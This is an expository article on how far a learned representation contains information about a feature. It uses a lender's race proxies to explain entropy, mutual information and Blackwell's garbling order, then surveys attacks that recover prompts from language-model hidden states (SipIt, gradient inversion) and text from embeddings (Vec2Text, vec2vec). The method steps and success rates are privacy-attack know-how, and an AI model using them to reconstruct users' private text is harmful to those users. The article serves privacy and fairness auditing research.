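# When a Learned Representation Holds the Same Information as a Named Feature

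## What it means for one representation to contain another

A trained machine-learning model turns each input into intermediate numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from them. Examples include the hidden state inside a language model and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that stands for a word, an image or a loan applicant. Representations often contain information about features that nobody explicitly entered, and engineers, regulators and courts all have reasons to ask whether a particular feature is present. They ask most often about protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race or sex, that a law restricts as grounds for decisions.

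Suppose a lender deletes the race field from its loan files and trains a model on the remaining fields, which are income, debts, employer, years at the current address and neighbourhood. In many cities, the neighbourhood code can still act as a proxy for race, meaning a variable that stands in for the protected attribute because the two are correlated. Is race still in the model?

Whether a representation contains a feature depends on what evidence an auditor would accept. She might find that the distribution of the model's internal numbers differs by applicants' race. Race is then *present* in the representation, whether or not anyone can read it out. She might train a probe, a small predictor whose only input is the representation, and find that it guesses race better than she could without the representation. Race is then *decodable* by that kind of predictor. Or she might change the part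 of the representation that carries race and find that the credit score changes, in which case the model *uses* race. A feature that is decodable or used must be present, but a present feature need not be either, and neither decodability nor use implies the other.

### Present, decodable, used

Su and Zhang (2026) formally define presence, decodability, and use in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, which audits a benchmark for predicting what a drone will do next. A feature is present in a representation, or "encoded" in their terms, if the two are statistically dependent. Decodability also depends on the choice of predictor family and error tolerance, so a linear predictor may fail to recover a feature that a flexible one recovers. Use depends on how the model's output responds to an intervention.

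They separate presence from decodability with an example in which M is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and the representation holds only M². The representation determines the size of M but not its sign. Since both signs are equally likely, the guess with the smallest average squared error is zero, which is also the best guess without the representation. M is therefore present, but by that measure of error no predictor decodes it. (By a measure that gave credit for getting the size right, a predictor could decode M.) To separate decoding from use, they take a representation that holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier whose output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly even though the classifier doesn't use it.

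These examples are constructed, but the same gaps occur in trained networks. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty grid, which it learned to do without error. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token collects information from the patches and is used to produce the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. They also ran the network on pairs of images, copied a token's values from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed. In the last layers, the probes recovered the count from a shape's token more than 90% of the time, but copying that token did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying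 one token could change the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held across 20 image pairs.

This result comes from one network on artificial pictures, and "weakly decodable" here refers to a linear predictor that sees one token. Still, it suggests that the lender's auditor can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether the model uses race.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will sort the object. Information can also be left over from earlier processing without any later step using it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes.

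Defining "use" also requires deciding where to intervene. Su and Zhang's definition intervenes on the feature itself. In the lender example, this means changing an applicant's race while keeping the same address, income and debts. The model's inputs stay the same, so its score does too, and the test finds no use of race however heavily the model relies on neighbourhood. Intervening on the representation instead detects the proxy, but it may also count reliance on house prices as use of race, since the same numbers may encode both. Researchers developed the formal definition of proxy use, for programs that make decisions, to try to distinguish the two.

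### Exact containment

A feature can be present in a representation to different degrees. Claude Shannon described the extreme case in a 1953 paper, and *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) gives the full proofs. In this case, a representation Z contains a feature S if and only if S is a function of Z, meaning that a fixed rule gives the correct value of S for every value of Z that can occur. Z and S are the same information if each is a function of the other. In the lender example, Z contains race if and only if no two applicants of different races share a value of Z.

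In *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022) use two short programs to illustrate what it means to carry the same information. One returns 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, and the other returns the words "Even" and "Odd". The outputs have no symbols in common, but they carry the same information because a reader with a two-line dictionary can translate either into the other. Similarly, a lender that replaces its race column with arbitrary codes, one per race, removes only the names and keeps the information.

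For many pairs of signals, neither contains the other. Hunt and colleagues give an example with four colours (red, orange, green and blue) and two functions, one for whether the colour is primary and the other for whether it appears on a traffic light. Neither function can be computed from the other, because each separates colours that the other groups together, so it makes no sense to ask which contains more information.

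The definition also doesn't limit how much computation the rule may take. Hunt and colleagues' third program returns 1 for an even number and runs forever on an odd one. By Shannon's definition it carries the same information as the other two, although someone waiting for its output on an odd number can never be sure that it won't still return 1. Exact containment can therefore be useless to someone who has to extract the information. This is the reason for keeping decodability separate from containment, and for the measure called usable information, which counts only what a restricted family of predictors can extract.

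### Counting bits

A neighbourhood code hardly ever fixes race, so the lender's auditor needs a measure of partial containment. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, provided the standard one. He measured uncertainty by entropy. If a feature takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits. A feature with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a feature whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. For two values with probabilities p and 1 − p, the usual shorthand is H(p).

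Knowing a representation Z may reduce the uncertainty about S. Write H(S|Z) for what remains on average once Z is known. The mutual information between them is the reduction:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The mutual information between S and Z is zero exactly when they are independent, so S is "present" in Z when it is above zero. Exact containment is at the other end of the scale, where H(S|Z) = 0 and Z leaves no uncertainty about S.

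Now simplify race to a variable S with two equally common values, and suppose that the lender's neighbourhood code, reduced to two values as well, matches S for 90% of applicants in each group. Before seeing the code, the auditor faces 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing it she has a guess that is right with probability 0.9, which leaves

H(0.1) = −(0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9) = 0.469 bits.

The code therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about race.

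The figure is lower than the neighbourhood code's 90% accuracy because nothing in the code shows which values are wrong. Shannon described the same situation with a lower error rate, using a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line's rate is less than 990 bits a second because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent gives 919. If the noise is so heavy that half the digits arrive wrong, the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin, and the same subtraction gives a rate of zero, whereas counting correct digits would give 500.

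Mutual information obeys a rule that matters for every model the lender could build. If Z comes from X by any computation, with or without added randomness, that has no separate access to S, then

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

This is the data processing inequality. Since Z adds no information about S once X is known, X and Z together carry exactly I(S;X). The pair carries at least as much information about S as Z alone, so I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X). Shannon's 1948 paper contains a forerunner of this result, which states that passing a source through a device never raises its entropy, and leaves it unchanged if a second device can undo the first.

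A model that sees only the lender's remaining fields cannot hold more information about race than those fields jointly contain, and the total can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Probe accuracy can still rise. In Huang and Chang's network, the image determined the count from the start, yet probes failed on early tokens and succeeded on late ones. The network had moved and rearranged the information it already had about the count until a linear predictor could read it from a single token.

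### Equal bits, unequal information

Give the lender a different field in place of the neighbourhood code. This one records race correctly for 53.1% of applicants and is blank for everyone else, with blanks equally common in both groups. Perhaps some applicants filled in an old form. A recorded entry removes the whole bit of uncertainty and a blank removes none, so the field carries 0.531 × 1 = 0.531 bits. (The general rule, which *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026) includes as a lemma, is that a field blank at random with probability e passes on exactly 1 − e of the information.)

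The neighbourhood code and the partial field tie to three decimal places. They are otherwise not much alike.

| | Neighbourhood code | Partial field |
|---|---|---|
| Information about race | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Best guess correct | 90% | 76.6% |
| Applicants whose race becomes certain | none | 53.1% |
| Share of one group found when 10% of the other group may be flagged by mistake | 90% | 63.1% |

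The 76.6% is the 53.1% of applicants whose race is on record plus half of the 46.9% whose entry is blank, since the auditor can only guess at those, with an even chance of being right. Hunt and colleagues quote Shannon's 1953 remark that two sources may have equal entropy but "certainly they are not producing the same information."

Statisticians have an exact test for when one signal makes another redundant. The redundant signal must be a garbling of the other, meaning that someone could produce it from the other by adding noise, without observing the feature again. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) represents each signal as a matrix of probabilities, with one column for each value of the feature. The signal κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ if κ₁ = λκ₂ for some third matrix of probabilities λ, which describes the noise.

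A recipe exists, for example, when a partial field is blank for only 20% of applicants. The recipe is to fill each blank by tossing a coin. Half of the tosses come out wrong, so the completed column is wrong for a random 10% of people, which makes it indistinguishable from the neighbourhood code. The code is therefore a garbling of this fuller field, and a lender holding the field would gain nothing by switching to the code. *Alignment of Polarized Sets* (2014) restates a result that a signal wrong with probability a is a garbling of one that is blank with probability b only when b is at most 2a, so 20% is the limit here.

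Neither the partial field nor the neighbourhood code is a garbling of the other. The field in the table is 46.9% blank, far past the limit. Filling its blanks with coin tosses gives a column that is right 76.6% of the time, and adding noise cannot raise that to 90%. In the other direction, both values of the code occur in both groups, so any entries made from it would sometimes be wrong, whereas the partial field's entries never are.

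A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell justifies this test. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell compared two ways of ranking signals. The first is garbling, which he described in the older vocabulary of sufficiency. Under the second, X ranks at least as high as Y if a decision-maker with X can achieve every pattern of expected losses that is achievable with Y, whatever the decision and the stakes. Blackwell's theorem is that the two rankings agree, so X is at least as good as Y for every decision if and only if Y is a garbling of X. One direction is easy to prove, because if Y is a garbling of X, someone who has X can generate Y from it and then act as she would have acted on Y. The converse is harder. In 1951 Blackwell proved it for features with two values, which is all that the binary S requires, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*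 (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removed that restriction.

Neither of the lender's signals is a garbling of the other, so by the theorem the neighbourhood code must be better for some decision and the partial field for another. Suppose the auditor gains one point for each applicant whose race she labels correctly, loses c points for each wrong label, and scores zero for anyone she leaves unlabelled. If she labels everyone using the neighbourhood code, she averages 0.9 − 0.1c points per applicant. With the partial field, she labels only the recorded cases once c is above 1, and averages 0.531. The code therefore gives her a higher score when c is below 3.69, and the partial field does when c is above it. When c is 10, the code is of no use to her, because she would do better to label nobody.

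A field can carry clearly more bits than another and still give worse guesses. A field that is blank for 30% of applicants carries 0.7 bits, compared with 0.531 for the neighbourhood code, but guesses based on it are correct 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the code. By the data processing inequality, garbling never raises the bit count, but a lower bit count does not prove garbling. Rauh and colleagues describe this as a difference between "Shannon information" and "Blackwell information."

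The tie also depends on the two groups being the same size. If one group makes up 10% of applicants and both signals work as before, the neighbourhood code carries 0.211 bits and the partial field 0.249. When the code points to the smaller group, it is right only half the time, because its mistakes about the much larger group are as numerous as its correct identifications of the smaller one. Guesses based on the code can therefore be at most 90% correct, which an auditor could match by assigning every applicant to the majority. The code contains information about race, but no predictor can use it to improve on that accuracy, whereas the partial field allows 95.3%. Readers can learn very little from a probe's accuracy without knowing the group sizes.

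The comparison can also depend on how finely the lender codes race. Rauh and colleagues construct two signals about a feature with three values. If two of those values are merged, both signals have exactly the same statistical relation to the merged feature. On the full feature, one signal carries 0.66 bits and the other 0.31, yet in one decision the signal with fewer bits has an expected payoff of 1/2 and the other only 3/8. Most of the extra bits concern a value that is irrelevant to that decision. A comparison that an auditor makes with race coded as two groups may therefore not hold when she codes it as three.

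A yes-or-no test for garbling is usually too strict for learned representations. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a less strict measure called deficiency, which is how far the best imitation of one signal, made from the other, differs from the original. *When is an Embedding Model More Promising than Another?* (2024) applies deficiency to embedding models and shows that if it is small in both directions, the two embeddings support nearly equal performance on any classification task. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) uses it to test whether one task's embedding includes another's, and notes that a deficiency of exactly zero is rare in practice.

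The lender's two signals show that a small deficiency is reassuring only when the stakes are ordinary. The auditor can imitate the neighbourhood code from the partial field by filling the blanks with coin tosses, and the result is off for about 13% of applicants. She can imitate the partial field from the code by passing on the code for a random 53.1% of applicants and leaving the rest blank, and that result is off for only about 5%. By this measure, the code comes closer to containing the partial field than the partial field does to containing the code. But the 5% are all confident entries that are false, and in the labelling game with a ten-point penalty they lose more points than all the correct labels earn.

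### Race in no single field

Each of those signals carries race by itself. A different case has two independent yes-or-no fields, A and B, each "yes" for half of all applicants. Let S be one group when A and B differ and the other when they agree. Logicians call this exclusive or, and write S = A XOR B.

Whether A is yes or no, half of the applicants belong to each group, so A carries 0 bits about race. The same is true of B. Together they carry 1 bit, which is all the information there is about race. The pair contains race exactly in Shannon's sense, because a table with four rows, one for each combination of A and B, gives race (S) without error. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) discusses the same trio as a standard oddity of Shannon's theory, because the third variable shares no information with either of the others alone but shares all of its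 information with the pair.

Testing each remaining field in the loan files for association with race, and dropping those that show one, would leave both A and B in. Whether an auditor then detects race in the pair depends on the probe. An ordinary linear regression of race on A and B finds no relationship. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted fields and applies a cut-off, can get three of the four combinations right. A predictor that can use combinations of fields gets all four. Real loan files are unlikely to contain a pair that cancels so perfectly, but two fields can have weak separate links to race and a much stronger joint one, and a model with many inputs has many pairs and triples to draw on.

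The strictest standard for keeping race out of a representation is zero mutual information between the two. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024) adopt this standard in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*. In one of their examples, a loan decision, a representation Y of the applicant's data should be as informative as possible about the decision while I(Y;S) = 0, where S is race. Fairness researchers call this condition perfect demographic parity, and privacy researchers call it perfect privacy. The neighbourhood code and the partial field both fail it. Deleting the race column is not enough to meet it, since the procedure that builds Y in the paper can use S. Even checking that I(Y;S) is zero requires records of race for at least a sample of applicants, so a lender that has discarded those records can neither build Y this way nor check it.

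The standard also has to apply to all the model's inputs together. One data vendor could sell the lender A and another could sell it B, each truthfully certifying that its data holds zero bits about race. A model that received both could still compute every applicant's race without error.

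## Recovering a prompt from a language model's internal states

Unlike the lender's few named fields, a language model's internal states are thousands of unlabelled numbers, computed from free text. Researchers often assumed that this computation loses some of the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the usual kind of language model, under idealised conditions, loses none of it.

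A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which keep a vector called the hidden state for each position in the prompt and update it layer by layer. A mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, so anything in the prompt that affects the prediction has to reach that state.

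Write r(s; θ) for the last state when the prompt is s and the model's parameters are θ. The theorem is that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

In other words the map from prompts to last states is injective: no two prompts collide.

This is surprising because parts of a transformer discard information. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the average from a vector's entries, so it gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). But a function can merge some inputs without merging any that occur in practice. Squaring sends 3 and −3 to the same number, but it gives different results for −3, 1 and 2. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and only the vectors they produce need to stay distinct.

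### Why collisions have probability zero

A toy model with two tokens shows the idea. Give token a the number e_a and token b the number e_b, and let the state after a two-token prompt be w₁ times the first token's number plus w₂ times the second's. The states for the prompts ab and ba then differ by

(w₁ − w₂)(e_a − e_b).

They collide only if w₁ = w₂ or e_a = e_b. If the four parameters are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of either equality is zero. In mathematical terms, the parameter values that satisfy either equality form a set of measure zero.

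A real transformer has no such neat formula, so Nikolaou and colleagues rely on a more general property, that of being real-analytic. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series. Polynomials, exponentials and common smooth activation functions are real-analytic, and so is any function built from them by addition, multiplication, division by a function that is never zero, or composition. A transformer is built entirely in this way, so its states are real-analytic functions of its parameters.

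Now take two different prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The two prompts collide at the parameter settings where h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so a single setting with h above zero is enough to show that these collisions have measure zero. The proof constructs such a setting. If the prompts differ at the last position, it switches off most of the network, so that the last state is just the token's vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, it sets one attention head to copy the token at the first mismatch into the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, so the settings at which any pair collides also have measure zero.

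A network with freshly randomised parameters therefore almost surely gives every prompt its own state. Training could undo this, because gradient descent doesn't change the parameters at random. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss that training reduces and η is the step size. With a single parameter and L = θ²/2, a step of size 1 sends every starting value to 0, while a step of size ½ halves each value, so different values stay different. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that for step sizes between 0 and 1, a transformer's training step behaves like the second case almost everywhere. It can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set of measure zero. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps, whichever batches of training data they use.

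The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and random starting parameters from a continuous distribution. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately and to other smooth training methods, including the optimiser Adam. It leaves out weight clipping, gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in practice, so the proof does not strictly cover the training runs behind today's models.

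Exceptions are also easy to build on purpose. A designer can give two tokens the same vector, so that any two prompts that differ only in which of those tokens they use produce the same internal states. This corresponds to e_a = e_b in the toy model. A designer can also give two positions the same vector and tune the other weights to hide the order of the tokens, which corresponds to w₁ = w₂.

The model's output would also retain the information about the prompt if the internal states were hidden. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the output. Under the same assumptions, two different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities.

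### Limited precision and the distance between states

The proof treats states as real numbers with endless digits, but computers store them to limited precision, which makes some collisions certain among long prompts. The last state of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits per entry, it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible states, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, and the count gives no reason to expect a collision between two prompts that a person might write.

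Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions among 100,000 prompts sampled from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting a collision was one millionth.

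Most random pairs of prompts have little in common, so the second test was more demanding. They took the ten prompts whose last states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They put the total at more than 343 billion pairs per model, for GPT-2 Small and for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collision. (The figure fits Gemma. GPT-2's vocabulary is about a fifth of the size and yields fewer pairs.)

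Von Strauss shows exactly how much distortion the states for any finite set of prompts can take before two of them can merge. If m is the smallest distance between two states, no two can merge as long as each moves by less than m/2. If states can move by m/2 or more, the closest two can both reach the midpoint between them. He then measured distances between states in Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 100,000 texts, and rounded the states to see when they merged. None merged at full precision or at 8 bits per entry. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs merged in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in its deeper layers.

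Nikolaou and colleagues also tried 4-bit rounding and found no collisions, but they rounded the model's weights. That produces a slightly different model, which still computes its states at high precision. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves, so each entry could take only about 16 values. His method spaces those values according to the largest entry in the layer, so a few extreme entries can make the spacing much coarser than a careful engineer would choose. The 1,713 collisions are therefore better evidence about his rounding method than about language models.

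### SipIt: one token at a time

An injective map has an inverse, but the theorem provides no way to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SipIt to do this. It relies on each position's state depending only on the token at that position and the tokens before it.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the secret prompt is ab. An attacker has a copy of the model and the states at both positions.

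1. She runs the model on a, on b and on c, and compares each result with the first state. Only a matches, so the first token is a.
2. She runs the model on aa, ab and ac, and compares each result with the second state. Only ab matches, so the second token is b.

This takes at most six trials, three for each position, while testing whole two-token prompts could take nine. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most about a million trials, while testing whole prompts could take roughly 10^94. SipIt usually needs far fewer than a million because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

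Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, made up of 90 meaningful sentences and 10 sequences of random tokens. It recovered all of them exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. An earlier gradient method, designed to find approximate prompts, recovered none. On 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

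The attacker in all these tests had the states at every position. With only the second state in the example above, she could not identify the first token before moving to the second, and would have to test whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) mistakenly describes SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from a single state.

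Attackers could plausibly obtain the full set of states, for example from a leaked cache or from a system that runs part of a model on a user's device and sends the results to a server. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied this situation with another method. At each position, they start with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's state matches the stolen one. They then look up the nearest real tokens, test them, and keep the first that reproduces the state.

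On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, they recovered 66.9% exactly when they considered 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered 100% at 0.65 seconds per token, while their method's best setting recovered 96% at about 31 seconds. Their method's errors were mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to many others. It rarely missed names, digits and technical terms, which have more distinctive vectors, so an imperfect attack still recovers much of what a user would want to keep private.

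### The last state alone

Researchers have trained decoders to guess a prompt from its last state alone. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, called an adapter, to convert that state into vectors that a second language model can take as input. The second model then writes a reconstruction of the prompt.

For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this method recovered about half of the tokens. The overlap score, which ignores word order, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. It fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, but the reconstructions preserved the general topic much better. In one case the true text was a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, and the reconstruction was a list for the 80th. To check that the second model was not just writing plausible Wikipedia text, Zhao and colleagues also trained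 on states paired with unrelated passages, and recovery fell sharply.

Longer inputs are harder still. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders on the last states of small language models after 512 tokens of input. The decoders identified about 5% of the tokens, hardly more than the 4.7% they identified from untrained networks. Decoders of this type can recover more, since they identified a third of the tokens from a transformer trained to reproduce its own input and over three quarters from another architecture trained the same way.

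Badger concludes that language models' last states contain little information about their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues call the same kind of state lossless. Both can be right because they use different tests. Badger accepts that different inputs in a finite dataset almost certainly have different states, but he counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inverse with limited computing, which he sets at about 96 hours on one V100 graphics processor. In the terms used for the lender, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the prompt is present, and Badger found that his decoders could not decode most of it, though a better decoder might recover more.

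The model may also not use much of the information present in its states. Bell looked for the 128 directions in a middle-layer state to which the model's loss is most sensitive. He then either removed those directions or kept only them, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. In Mistral 7B, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, removing them changed the predictions by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats, while keeping only them changed the predictions by 5 to 10 nats, enough to make the predictions useless. The model can therefore do without the information in these directions, even though small changes along them have large effects.

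The pattern held in all seven newer models that Bell tested but reversed in the three GPT-2 models, where removing the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only them. These results are tentative, partly because he estimated the directions in the larger models from just 200 examples, and they changed when he used a different half of the data. Bell links the reversal to GPT-2's older design and shorter training. Whatever the cause, findings from GPT-2 Small, the model in which both recovery methods had their main tests, may not generalise to other models.

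States from different prompts also remain distinct within those 128 directions. The distance from a typical state to its nearest neighbour shrinks, but only about as much as it would for 128 directions chosen at random. So the same prompt can be encoded both in the part of a state used for the prediction and in the part that is not.

Bell looked for noise that would hide the prompt while leaving the state useful. A noisy state is a garbling of the clean one, so an attacker can never learn more from it than from the clean state. But none of the 1,536 noise patterns he tried achieved both moderate usefulness and even moderate privacy against an attacker who knew the pattern.

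### Recovering text from embeddings

Search systems often store a passage of text as a single vector, called a text embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A company may send these vectors to an outside database without sending the text. Researchers were asking whether the database's operator could recover the text before Nikolaou and colleagues proved their theorem, and *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known answer.

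An embedding mixes the whole passage together, so Vec2Text, a method from Morris and colleagues, checks a complete guess rather than one token at a time. A model trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings first produces a rough guess from the target embedding. Vec2Text then embeds the guess and gives a second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding, and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a corrected text, and the cycle repeats. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target, helps greatly. The attacker must be able to submit text to the embedding model but doesn't need access to its weights.

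| Embedding model and text length | First guess exact | Exact after 50 corrections | Exact with beam search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced patients' names with invented ones. They recovered the full name in 89% of cases but the exact note in only 26%. An auditor interested in one attribute can therefore badly underestimate what an attacker learns by looking only at the rate of exact recovery. Adding a little random noise was a fairly good defence in their tests. It cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and made search only about 2% worse, but they had not designed the attack to cope with noise.

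Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring differences in capitalization, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 18.5% and 31.6% from Mistral's embedding model. Many of the health questions follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess.

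Elaasar and Lopes also tested GTR-base. Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of the text from this embedding model, but Elaasar and Lopes recovered no more than 14.8% of any type of text. They allowed up to five corrections without beam search, and tested on texts unlike those they had trained on. The gap comes from these differences in the attack and the texts, so a low recovery rate is weak evidence that an embedding holds little information.

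### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

Two embedding models give the same sentence quite different vectors, often of different lengths. The vectors still hold the same information, by Shannon's definition, if each is a function of the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text embedded by both.

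In vec2vec, each model has two adapters. One feeds the model's embeddings into a shared network that maps them to a common space, and the other maps from that space back to the model's own embeddings. There are no matched pairs to train on, so training uses three indirect goals. Translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from the second model's real ones, a vector translated there and back should return to where it began, and texts that were close together should stay close.

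Jha and colleagues tested their method by translating embeddings of held-out texts and finding each translation's nearest match among 8,192 real embeddings from the second model. For one pair of models, with GTR as the target, the nearest match was the right text 99% of the time. The untranslated vectors did no better than chance, and a standard method for matching two clouds of points almost never ranked the right text first. *mini-vec2vec (2025)* uses simpler, linear transformations for the same kind of alignment.

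The translations were close but not exact, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the correct vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. Picking one text out of 8,192 takes 13 bits, far fewer than specifying a whole passage. The test therefore shows that the two models share enough information to identify a text among several thousand, but it doesn't show how much fine detail each model keeps that the other loses.

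In Shannon's strict sense, the two could hold the same information even if no such translator existed. If both models are injective, giving every text in a collection its own vector, then a table that lists both vectors for each text translates perfectly in either direction, however differently the models arrange their vectors. Vec2vec adds evidence that the arrangements are similar enough for someone to learn the translation without the table. An attacker who steals embeddings from an unfamiliar model could therefore translate them into GTR's space and try Vec2Text there.

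### What follows from holding the whole prompt

Suppose the lender pastes each loan file into a language model as text. If the model's internal state determines the prompt, it also determines every feature that can be computed from the prompt, because one could recover the prompt and then compute the feature. Such features include the applicant's neighbourhood and whether the file contains an even number of commas. This is true whether the model has learned to assess credit or is randomly initialised.

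Race may not be a function of the file, but its statistical link to the file carries over whole. By the data processing inequality, the state Z can hold no more information about race S than the file X does. If the file is also a function of the state, the inequality holds in the other direction too, so

I(S;Z) = I(S;X).

If a file includes the neighbourhood code, every injective state computed from that file contains at least the code's 0.531 bits of information about race. An auditor who finds race in the state therefore learns about the lender's files, but not about how this model differs from any other.

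The same thing happens in models much simpler than a transformer. Suppose a credit score is the sum of an applicant's fields, each multiplied by a randomly chosen weight. Two different files have zero probability of getting exactly the same score, because the weights would have to satisfy an exact equation. The unrounded score therefore determines the whole file, including the applicant's neighbourhood. Rounding it to three digits would give many files the same score, though the lender's decisions might hardly change.

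An encrypted loan file is a useful comparison. With a given key, encryption must turn different files into different ciphertexts, or nobody could decrypt them. Even without the key, someone with unlimited time could usually recover the file from an ordinary ciphertext by trying every key and keeping the one that gives a sensible loan file. Nobody can do this in practice, because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. The exception is a random key that is as long as the file and used only once, which makes the ciphertext statistically independent of the file, so it contains none of the file's information. An ordinary ciphertext does contain what the file reveals about race, as the language model's state does.

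A language model's states and encrypted text differ in who can read them. Encryption is supposed to leave someone without the key no better off than guessing, even about a single field, so a lender that had only encrypted files and no key could not use them to discriminate by race or to predict who would repay. A language model's later layers must be able to use its states, and outsiders can often recover a topic or a name from them without recovering the whole text. A measure of usable information would therefore distinguish the states from the ciphertext, while mutual information may not. The model's weights act partly as a key, since anyone who has them and the states at every position can run SipIt to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore argue that companies should protect stored states as they protect prompts, although whether the states are personal data is a legal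 question.

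## Inferring patients' genes from a warfarin dosing model

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues inferred patients' genetic variants using a model that predicts how much of the drug warfarin a patient needs. They called this method "model inversion". SipIt and Vec2Text work backwards from numbers that a model computed from the secret text, but Fredrikson and colleagues had no such numbers. The more general name is attribute inference, which *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) defines as using a model and an incomplete record to infer the missing part.

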